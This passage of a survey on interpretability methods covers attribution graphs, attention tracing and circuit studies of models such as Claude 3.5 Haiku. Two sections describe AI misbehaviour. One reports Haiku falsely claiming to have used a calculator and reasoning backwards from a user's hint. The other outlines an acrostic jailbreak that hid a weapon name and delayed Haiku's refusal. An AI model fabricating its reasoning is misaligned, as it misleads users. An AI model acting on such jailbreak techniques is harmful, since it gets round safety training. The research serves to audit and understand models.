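The version grouped by a person, which is the example on Neuronpedia, is easy to read, but only 30% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through its 21 features. The automatic version raises this share to 53% but uses 22 times as many features. The graph had 1,182 features before grouping, and Birardi and Paulo do not report its replacement score, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 47% comes from error nodes and how much from the 724 features that the automatic method left out.

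They also tested whether the groups had the expected effect on the model. For each of the 49 other states, they suppressed the features for that state, its city and its capital, and amplified the features from the Dallas graph, to see whether Gemma would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the hand-made groups. It never worked with random features from the same layers. When they amplified the most influential features regardless of their labels, it worked for at most 6 states, even though these features had up to 2.9 times as much influence in the graph.

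The 21 features changed the answer almost as often as the much larger set did, despite having a far lower replacement score. The features that decide between possible answers may carry only a small part of the total influence, as with "a" and "an" in the Qwen-3 models. A diagram with a replacement score of 0.30 could therefore still capture the step people care about.

The comparison tests only the choice of features to amplify. The features to suppress always came from the automatic method, because nobody had labelled the graphs for the other states. The researchers also tried seven combinations of features and a range of strengths for each swap, and counted the swap as a success if any attempt worked. The random and high-influence features had a similar choice of strengths, so the gap between methods is more informative than the success rates.

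On other subjects, the same method redirected the answer in 73% of 2,450 swaps between US states and 78% of 90 swaps between book authors, but only 42% of 132 swaps between company founders and 19% of 90 swaps between painters. Random features never redirected more than 8% of answers. Birardi and Paulo can't say whether the weaker results are due to their grouping, the graphs or the dictionary. All of the prompts required the model to recall two linked facts, so the scores for the Dallas graph may not be typical of other kinds of prompt.

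### How small a part of the model reproduces the output

Pruning relies on the assumption that a small part of the computation produces most of the answer. Replacement and completeness scores can't confirm this, because they are sums of influence shares, calculated without running the model on the remaining nodes alone. A score of 0.70 does not mean that those nodes would produce the right token 70% of the time.

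*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) reports this kind of test on ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The nodes in its graphs are the model's internal states at each layer and token, not features. Each connection is an attention head copying from one token to another, an MLP layer processing a token, or the residual stream carrying information forward. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million connections.

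The researchers ranked the connections into each node by the size of the numbers they carry. Starting from the output, they repeatedly added the highest-ranked connection available until they reached a chosen number. They then set all the other connections to zero, ran the model, and compared its predictions with the original ones using the total variation distance:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left| P(v) - \hat{P}(v) \right|$$

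Here $P(v)$ is the probability the full model gives token $v$, and $\hat{P}(v)$ is the probability the reduced model gives it. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no token has nonzero probability under both.

On several thousand Wikipedia passages, keeping about 0.1% of the connections was enough to recover the model's most likely token. Keeping about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability, and going beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many connections. So a small subgraph can explain which token a model ranks first, but explaining the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives takes far more connections.

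The finding supports pruning, since most connections make little difference to the top token. It gives less reason to expect that the pruned graph would be readable. One connection through an MLP layer combines the effects of thousands of neurons, which a transcoder would break down into many features. Even 0.1% of 5 million connections is 5,000, which a person would struggle to follow.

The required size also varies with the prompt. The ten models generally needed more connections when they were less certain of the next token, though the correlation was modest, averaging 0.22. They needed fewer when the predicted word was common. Prompts that required more computation in one model also tended to require more in the others, with an average correlation of 0.52. Graphs of rare words and uncertain predictions may therefore be harder to simplify, whichever dictionary researchers use.

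Kervadec and colleagues point out that their ranking is a shortcut, because a large contribution isn't always an important one. A better method might find even smaller subgraphs. Setting connections to zero can also put the model into states that never occur in normal use, which may make a subgraph look less adequate than it is. They tried a gentler way of removing attention connections and got consistent results, but have not yet tried replacing the removed connections with their average values.

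Attention accounts for more than 99% of the connections in these graphs but only about half of those in the 0.1% that recover the top token. The rest are MLP operations (about 20%) and the residual stream (about 30%). Attention's share rises again as the subgraph grows beyond 1% of connections. Very few attention connections matter for a given token, and an attribution graph does not show how the model selects them from millions.

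## Behaviours decided by where the model looks

An attribution graph shows what an attention head copied from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the token it copied from. On many prompts, that is the interesting part of the computation.

### How a head chooses a token

At each position in the text, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position the head is working on (the query side), and $x_k$ the residual stream at a position it could draw on (the key side). Leaving aside a constant, the score is

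$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the table of learned weights that makes up the head's QK circuit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

Finally, the head adds $\sum_{k \le q} \alpha_{qk} W_{OV}\, x_k$ to the residual stream on the query side, where $W_{OV}$ is its OV circuit.

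An earlier feature can therefore change what the head copies, through $x_k$, or where it copies from, through the weights $\alpha$. Attribution graphs include only the first effect, because researchers hold $\alpha$ at the values recorded on the prompt. If a head put 90% of its attention on one token, the arrow weights include 0.9 as a constant, and the graph doesn't show which features produced that value. Hanna and Ameisen still froze attention this way in their 2026 study of planning. They point out that the direct effects in their graphs are exact but exclude the features' effects on attention patterns.

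Freezing attention also hides which heads carried information from one feature to another. Each arrow adds up the contributions of all the heads, and chains of heads, that could have carried it.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless. They suspect that attention is the key part of the computation on a wide variety of prompts, and they describe two of these failures in detail.

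### Aunt Sally and the end of World War II

In one failure, the prompt opens with a sentence about happy visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off after *Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier "Sally" token connect directly to the output and to features that promote "Sally". This shows that the model said "Sally" because the word had appeared before, but not why it copied that word instead of another.

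Researchers could already explain this behaviour well in much simpler models. A model with two attention layers and no MLP layers can learn induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. In this example, the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the previous "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally". Older methods could recover this mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards in this case.

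In the other failure, the missing step is harder to guess. The prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". According to the graph, this answer comes mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which is active on the correct answer, and also from a direct path from the letter B in the question. Neither path shows how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

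By investigating further by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers then proposed a mechanism:

1. An attention head copies the information "B" to the "1945" token.
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, a head looks for a "correct answer" feature, attends to "1945" and copies the "B" from there.
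4. This leads later heads to attend to the letter B itself.

The experiments supported only the existence and importance of the "correct answer" features. The rest was conjecture, and Ameisen and colleagues described another possible explanation for the direct path from the letter. The model might tag "B" and "1945" with a shared marker, which would let a head at the end of the prompt attend directly to the right letter.

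*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general objection. A model reads from left to right. If the options come before the question, the model processes them without the information needed to tell which is correct, so no "correct answer" feature could be active there. Yet models can also answer questions in this format. According to the post, the attention heads that most directly affect the answer in Meta's Llama 3 models show signs of a similar mechanism whether the question or the options come first.

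The objection doesn't rule out the proposal for the World War II prompt, where the question comes first. The author tested only Llama 3 and acknowledges that a list of heads gives an incomplete picture, since a "correct answer" mechanism might run through the same heads as another mechanism. But the argument shows that "correct answer" features can't fully explain how models handle multiple choice.

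### Splitting a score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to add the missing information. The method works because the score before the softmax, $s_{qk}$, is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_q$ when $x_k$ is fixed, and vice versa. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features.

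The researchers first write the residual stream at each position as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is the direction in which it writes, $b$ is a constant bias and $e$ is the reconstruction error. Multiplying out the score gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e$$

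Here $i$ indexes the query-side features and $j$ indexes the key-side features. Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

The number of feature pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features on each side, one head would have 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. The researchers sort the feature pairs by size and read the largest, an approach they describe as somewhat brute force.

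To know which heads to examine, researchers also have to split each arrow into the contributions of individual heads, called head loadings. With transcoders, this takes a lot of computation because information can pass through several heads on its way from one feature to another. If each layer had 16 heads and information could also skip the layer, there would be about 1.4 million ($17^5$) possible routes between two features five layers apart. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

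Kamath and colleagues avoid it by putting features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. They considered three ways to do this. The first adds features for the output of each attention layer. The second uses the multi-token transcoder, the team's earlier attempt to imitate an attention layer. Each feature in a multi-token transcoder has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, according to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In both of these versions, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

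The researchers therefore chose the remaining option, which uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, head $h$ then contributes

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

to the arrow. In this formula, $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV circuit, and $\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$ is the attention it pays from the target's position $p_t$ to the source's position $p_s$. A reader can start from any arrow between two tokens, see which heads carried it, and look up the pairs of features that made these heads attend there.

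### Aunt Sally with attention included

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers wanted to know how the first "Sally" token gets the information that "Aunt" came before it, and why the second "Aunt" token attends to that "Sally" token.

The mechanism begins with a step from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Most of the arrows between these two tokens connect a feature for "Aunt" with a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt", and nearly all the strong ones run through the same few heads. The scores of these heads come mainly from pairing "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. So when the model reads a first name, these heads attend to the title in front of it.

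The model has to produce the name after the second "Aunt", and a small set of heads carries the information to that token from "Sally". Two kinds of pair explain why the heads attend to "Sally". One makes them attend to any name, and the other to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, the researchers selected the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most to the connection between the two tokens. They changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where these heads compute their scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

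The number of heads is surprisingly large for such a simple behaviour. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they needed to change less than half as many to get the same effect.

A variant of the prompt uses *Aunt Mary Sue* instead, and Haiku continues *Aunt Mary* with "Sue". Here the heads match "Mary" on the query side with "token after Mary" on the key side, as in the textbook account of induction. Separately, they match features for names of aunts and uncles on both sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. The heads also generally tend to attend to names, whatever the current token is. The researchers call their picture a dramatic oversimplification even for this sentence.

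A 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread applied the same analysis to a head that matches words more loosely, in poetry. An ordinary induction head matches a word with the token that followed its earlier occurrence. When the model processes the second token of "gleam", this head attends to the line break after "dream", and the pairs involve a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

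### Opposites, correct answers and bananas

Kamath and colleagues also returned to the French prompt for the opposite of "small", whose original graph left out the step from "opposite" to "large". The arrows from smallness to largeness run through a limited number of heads, which attend to "petit" partly because of "opposite" features on the query side and partly because of adjective features on the key side. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the probability of "grand" fell considerably, and Haiku began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. This is good evidence that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite and that the word "opposite" activates them, an explanation the Haiku study could only suggest.

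The model's behaviour on the multiple-choice prompt is partly explained. The heads that carry the letter B tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to the tokens of option A or C. They consider the mechanism validated, so the third step of their earlier proposal now has direct support.

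The original graph was disappointing because it did not explain how Haiku knows that 1945 is correct, and the new graph leaves this mostly unanswered. It suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945 as the end of World War II with features for the end of the war on the question's tokens. Attention no longer hides the rest of the explanation, but reconstruction error does, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

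Knowing which features steer these heads has also helped explain why models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly when the context is harmful. In work published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers traced the failure to a single refusal feature on the query side, which kept the heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing this feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. An ordinary attribution graph holds the heads' choice fixed, so it could not have shown whether the heads failed to select the correct answer or a later step replaced it.

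The most surprising result came from a new prompt that asks Haiku to answer yes or no to *The color of a banana is yellow?* Haiku answers "Yes", and if "yellow" is replaced with "red", it answers "No". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does.

With "yellow", the answer comes from a feature for plausible properties of things, and with "red", from a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features get their strongest inputs from much the same kinds of features on the "banana" token, so the features alone don't explain why the answers differ. The difference is in which heads carry the information. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises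 the score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads, and "red" and "banana" do the reverse.

In the yellow prompt, the researchers inhibited one "yellow" feature and activated one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head also changed the answer. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because several checks must all succeed before the model accepts a statement.

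The same heads respond to arithmetic. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. The heads seem to use features for numbers that are five apart, and there is no clear sign that the model computes the sum first. So Haiku may check a sum differently from how it adds, and the well-documented addition circuit would not have led anyone to expect this.

### Costs and remaining gaps

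Transcoders were attractive because a feature's effect through an MLP layer does not depend on the input. Kamath and colleagues lost this property when they switched to sparse autoencoders. In their graphs, effects through an MLP layer are no longer linear, and the arrows may be hard to interpret or apply only to the exact prompt. These graphs also have no underlying replacement model, so the replacement scores and other measurements made with transcoders on 18L can't be carried over to them.

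QK attribution explains a head's scores, but each token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose that a head gives "Sally" a score of 3 and the only other candidate a score of 1. "Sally" then gets 88% of the attention. If the other score rises to 3, "Sally" gets only 50%, although its own score and the terms that add up to it have not changed. The method also produces the terms for the other tokens, including the negative ones, but researchers have to search through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend to a different token.

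The role of position is also not fully explained. If a passage mentions several people with titles, the model should connect a name with the nearest title, but Kamath and colleagues left open how it does so. In many models, positional information is not part of the residual stream and is added when an attention head computes its scores, so the basic formula has to be adapted.

A behaviour can also be spread over many heads, each with its own QK circuit. Ameisen and colleagues warned that looking at heads one at a time can be misleading in such cases, and the 3% to 10% of heads needed for Aunt Sally suggest that this is a practical concern. None of the new case studies covers the invented acronym, so the idea that "National" works by guiding attention is still a guess.

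### Different circuits for the same task

A graph that includes attention still covers only one prompt, and the reasons heads attend can change from one prompt to the next. Franco, Rohr and colleagues studied this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (first released in February 2026), using a standard test called indirect object identification. Given *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to*, the model should answer "Mary".

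Their method, ACC++, works on the original model without transcoders or autoencoders. It takes one head that attends from one token to another and asks which earlier parts of the model caused this. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the residual stream into the separate outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers.
2. Break the head's QK matrix into independent directions, $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$, each of which works like a channel that the head can read. Every combination of an earlier component and a channel is a possible signal.
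3. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the causes.

Repeating this for each earlier head that sent a signal gives a circuit for the prompt. Because the method ranks signals by the final attention weight, it accounts for the competition between tokens. It also produces much smaller circuits than its predecessor. For Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit on this task shrank from about 7,100 connections to 215.

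Franco and colleagues traced prompts that GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B answered correctly, varying the order of the names and using 15 wordings. They compared the circuits for each pair of prompts by calculating the share of their combined connections that appeared in only one circuit, and grouped prompts with similar circuits.

No single circuit worked for all the prompts. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two clear groups depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia, the groups were smaller and more numerous, and they depended on the wording. So two models of similar size can give the same correct answers but be sensitive to different features of the prompt.

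The two groups in GPT-2 use many of the same heads. One of these, in layer 9, copies the recipient's name to the output. In *Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to*, the recipient is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal into the token "to", and the copying head matches the two. In *While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to*, the recipient comes first. This signal would pick the wrong person, so the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure instead.

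An attribution graph with frozen attention would show a name copied to the output in both cases. Generalising from one graph is also risky, even if the graph includes attention, because swapping the order of two names was enough to change the mechanism.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model called mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and the same components often received different signals in different languages. Circuits for related languages were more alike, but they call this only suggestive because they compared just six pairs of languages.

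A language model also described each signal, and each description was tested to see whether it fitted the contexts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random ones.

| Model | Components in the average circuit | Connections | Signals with a description that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 31% |

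The share was lowest in the largest and most recent model. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on models like Haiku, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Passing the test also means only that a description is better than chance.

ACC++ explains why a head attended to a token, which an attribution graph doesn't. But when the signal comes from an MLP layer, ACC++ doesn't trace what made the layer produce it, as an attribution graph would. The World War II question probably needs both methods, because the year has to be recognised before a head can attend to it.

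### Readable attention layers

Several groups are trying to make attention easier to read, so that one graph can cover both attention and MLP layers. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University extended circuit tracing with Complete Replacement Models, which substitute readable parts for both kinds of layer. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Features that stand in for attention appear as a separate type of node, and the interface lists the pairs of query and key features that explain where each one attends. The release dates from April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Kamath and colleagues rejected two other ways of adding attention features because errors piled up, so it makes sense to check how much of such a graph comes from error nodes before relying on it.

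Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the influence carried by attention then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads were enough, compared with more than forty before. Computing an attribution graph took minutes instead of hours.

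These are the clearest measured gains in this area, but they come from a small model that researchers modified. A developer could train a model this way from the start. Someone using this method to investigate an existing model would be explaining a different one, and would first have to show that the two models reach their answers in the same way.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match, without changing the model. In language models, the method found directions for categories of meaning and for binding, the kind of link between "B" and "1945" that Ameisen and colleagues had proposed as an alternative explanation.

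It is not known how many more prompts become readable when a graph includes attention. Kamath and colleagues call their addition "a significant qualitative improvement" and support this with case studies. The obvious test is to collect the Haiku prompts whose original graphs failed because of attention, redraw the graphs with head loadings and QK attributions, and count how many now make sense. This would also show how often an explanation of the attention leads only to an error node, as with the World War II question.

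## Long prompts, spread-out reasoning and things the model did not do

Frozen attention and reconstruction error explain only some of the failures. Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them no insight:

- The reasoning doesn't come down to one decisive token.
- The prompt is long.
- The model takes many internal steps to reach the token.
- The prompt contains obscure names or disguised wording.
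- The researcher wants to know why the model did *not* do something.
- The model copies a word from earlier in the text.

Copying is an attention problem, and obscure or disguised prompts fill the graph with error nodes. The other four situations would remain difficult even if researchers could read attention perfectly and the transcoder made no errors. The list doesn't show how often each situation occurs, so we can't tell which causes most failures.

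### Behaviour without a decisive token

Each graph explains one output token, which is enough when a single token can stand for the whole behaviour. For example, Haiku's refusals very often begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so a graph of that token is a good stand-in for the decision to refuse. No single token represents a summary or a long argument in this way, and graphing every token would be impractical. At one to two hours per graph, a 300-token answer would take one person 300 to 600 hours, and they would still have to work out how the graphs fit together.

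Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which spreads a conclusion over several sentences. Graphs can still help if the researcher knows where to look. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku three versions of a problem that ends with multiplying a number by five and rounding down. In all three, Haiku wrote a number with 8 as its first decimal digit, but the graphs for that digit were very different:

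- When the number was the square root of 0.64, the graph contained features for taking the square root of 64. Haiku had done the calculation it described.
- When the number was the cosine of 23,423, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation and suggested a guess.
- When the user added that they had already worked out the answer as 4, features for 4 and 5 activated features for 4 divided by 5. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer.

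The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer to 1, 2 or 3. Haiku changed its intermediate value to fit the suggestion in the cosine problem, but still ended with the correct answer in the square root problem.

This result is useful because the written reasoning alone would not reliably separate the three cases. But the researchers chose problems in which one digit is enough to tell the cases apart, and they had a clear guess about what they would find. They point out that the experiment doesn't simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to look for.

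The decisive token is harder to find in ordinary mistakes. Tan and colleagues used four language models to identify the first wrong token in each of a set of wrong answers on standard tests. On the three tests for which they report agreement, at least two of the four models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%. Most mistakes therefore seem to have an approximate starting point. On the coding test, however, the team could not identify the first wrong token in 43% of the wrong answers.

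### Long prompts and long chains of steps

As of March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled their method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Many realistic tasks are longer. In the study by Tan and colleagues, inputs averaged 54 tokens for instruction following, 116 for mathematics, 169 for coding and 12,374 for acting as an agent.

The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the number of possible arrows grows roughly with the square of that length. With 235 active features per token, as in the largest dictionary for Haiku, a prompt of 100 tokens has about 23,500 active features and up to 276 million pairs. A prompt of 12,374 tokens would have about 2.9 million active features and roughly 15,000 times as many pairs. Faster code would help compute such a graph, but a person would still have to read it.

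The readable part may not have to grow as quickly. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that their pruned graphs often have nodes in every layer at the last token but only in the early layers at the tokens before it. This suggests that the model often gathers the information it needs in the early layers and then does most of its computation at the last token.

Tan and colleagues found that influence can also be concentrated in very few words. In 60 wrong answers from all four tests, they hid the most influential input tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average, so the explanation of a mistake in a long text may be short. However, the model did not necessarily choose the right token instead, and the method had to process the whole input to find which tokens mattered.

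Tan and colleagues could handle long inputs because their graphs have no features, only one node for each layer and token, and because they computed many arrows in a single pass. With their smallest model, a text of 63 tokens took 0.05 seconds and one of 1,508 tokens took 2.67 seconds, about 50 times as long for about 24 times as many tokens. These times are manageable, but each node stands for the model's entire internal state at one layer and token, so nobody can label its meaning.

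Long chains of internal steps are a problem for attribution graphs even on short prompts, because the graph loses some influence to error nodes at every step. Each step also adds nodes to label and group. Lindsey and colleagues report that for longer or more complex prompts, understanding can be "out of reach entirely".

A model that writes down its intermediate steps probably needs fewer internal steps for each token. This could make each graph simpler, but the researcher would then have to choose which of many tokens to graph. Tan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by switching off the models' long written reasoning on every test except the agent test. When they switched it back on for 21 instruction-following cases, 16 kept the same classification.

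### Why a graph can't show what stayed inactive

Attribution graphs contain only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. An arrow's weight is proportional to the activation of the feature it starts from, so inactive features would have no outgoing arrows, and the method leaves them out.

Suppose a feature for being unable to answer has a threshold of 2. General features for a conversation with an assistant raise its pre-activation by 5, and features for a famous person lower it by 4. The result, 1, is below the threshold, so the feature stays inactive and the model answers the question. The graph would omit the feature, along with the −4 contribution that allowed the model to answer.

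Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand and trace what suppressed it, but they first have to suspect that particular feature. Haiku's largest dictionary has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active at each token. For every active feature, there are more than 100,000 inactive ones, and nearly all of them are irrelevant.

Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this by comparing two similar prompts. They asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name they expected it not to know. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan and apologised that it could not answer for Batkin. The researchers looked at the features active on at least one of the prompts.

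On the Batkin prompt, a group of "can't answer" features was active. They were activated partly by features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so "can't answer" seems to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names also contributed. On the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, which were weaker or inactive. A graph of "Basketball" alone would not have shown this suppression, because it would not have included the features that Jordan's name had switched off.

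The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku refuse, and most of the effects needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

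The comparison also helped explain why Haiku, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had apparently treated recognising the name as knowing the answer.

This approach needs a second prompt that differs from the first in just the right way. Such a prompt is easy to find when comparing a famous name with an unknown one. The right comparison is much less obvious when a model misses a flaw in an argument or doesn't mention a relevant risk.

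### A refusal that came late

Lindsey and colleagues found the same limit when they studied a request that got around Haiku's safety training. The user hid the name of a weapon in the first letters of several words and asked how to make it. Haiku spelled out the word, began to answer, and refused only in its second sentence.

The graphs explain the beginning and end of this reply reasonably well. Haiku worked out each letter from its own word and did not combine the letters internally into the name of the weapon, so it had nothing harmful to recognise until it had written the name. It refused later, when features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence.

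It is less clear why Haiku did not refuse as soon as it had written the word. The graphs for the next few tokens show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph "fails to tell us why a refusal circuit didn't activate".

The researchers had to look for the missing features by hand, comparing the prompt with a direct version of the request, which Haiku refuses at once. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active on the spelled-out word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the direct request. The researchers suspected that Haiku had not yet connected the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this, they took a feature for making such a weapon and activated it on the spelled-out word at ten times its later level. This activated features for harmful requests and could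 make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to the weapon in general raised the probability of a refusal to at most 6%.

So the explanation came from a well-chosen comparison and an experiment. The graph mainly helped to rule out the possibility that Haiku had been considering a refusal all along, and even that conclusion is fairly weak, because the transcoder can miss a path that the model used. The researchers raise the same doubt about the cosine problem, where Haiku might have done some calculation that the graph did not show.

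Looking at connections across the whole model, instead of on a single prompt, doesn't remove the difficulty. Researchers have to filter these connections to make them readable. An obvious filter, keeping only connections between features that are active together, would delete the ones that matter here, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and looking for inactive features that become active. This would produce a list of candidates without a second prompt, but it would take many additional experiments.

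### A count split into many features

A graph can also be hard to understand because its features divide up something the model treats as a whole. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and estimate whether the next word will fit.

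An attribution graph showed these steps quite clearly. Features for the current position and the line width activated features for the distance to the end of the line. The distance features combined with features for the expected next word to predict a line break. The researchers had first looked for the mechanism without a graph and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

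The graph did not show that the position features belong together. Each of the ten features is active over a range of positions, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. For most positions, two are active at once, and their relative strength indicates the exact position. The researchers found that the model's internal states for 150 different character counts lie along a single smooth curve, which twists through about six dimensions. The ten features mark places along this curve.

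The curve makes the next step much easier to describe. Imagine, as a simplification, that the position $i$ and the line width $k$ are both angles on a circle, with $\varphi$ degrees for each character. An attention head can rotate one circle against the other by a fixed amount before comparing them, which gives a score of

$$s = \cos\big(\varphi\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model represented the character count and the line width as points on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line. Haiku uses several such heads with different values of $\varepsilon$, because one head could not distinguish, for instance, between 5 and 17 remaining characters.

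Described in terms of features, the same comparison is a long list of feature pairs. If the line width also had ten features, there would be 100 pairs to examine for each head, and 300 for three heads. Even if every entry were correct, a reader might not notice that they all describe one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

Their experiments support the simpler description. They replaced the part of Haiku's internal state that lies in the curve's six dimensions with the average for a different character count, and this was enough to change where Haiku broke the line. However, they found the curve by collecting a family of related features and then studying the geometry by hand. They say this takes a lot of effort and works best for quantities researchers already know how to measure, such as a character count. It would be much harder for a concept like politeness.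 They also used a different type of dictionary, a crosscoder with 10 million features, so a transcoder could have a different number of features for the same curve.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found features that are each active over a range of positions. Its automatic labels often missed these features' role in counting. The follow-up is an informal web publication, but this finding fits the mistakes researchers made when labelling the addition features.

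### Tracing a concept instead of a token

Some of the limits come from using an output token as the target of the graph. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, chose a different target. They start with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal state. If $\theta$ is the direction that the probe has learned and $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the probe's score is

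$$S = \theta^{\top} x^{\ell}$$

The graph now traces which features raised or lowered this score, and otherwise works as before. For example, a report on harassment might quote an abusive message, and the model might continue with the word "removed". An ordinary graph would explain why the model chose "removed", while the new graph would explain how it recognised the abuse, which the next word doesn't express.

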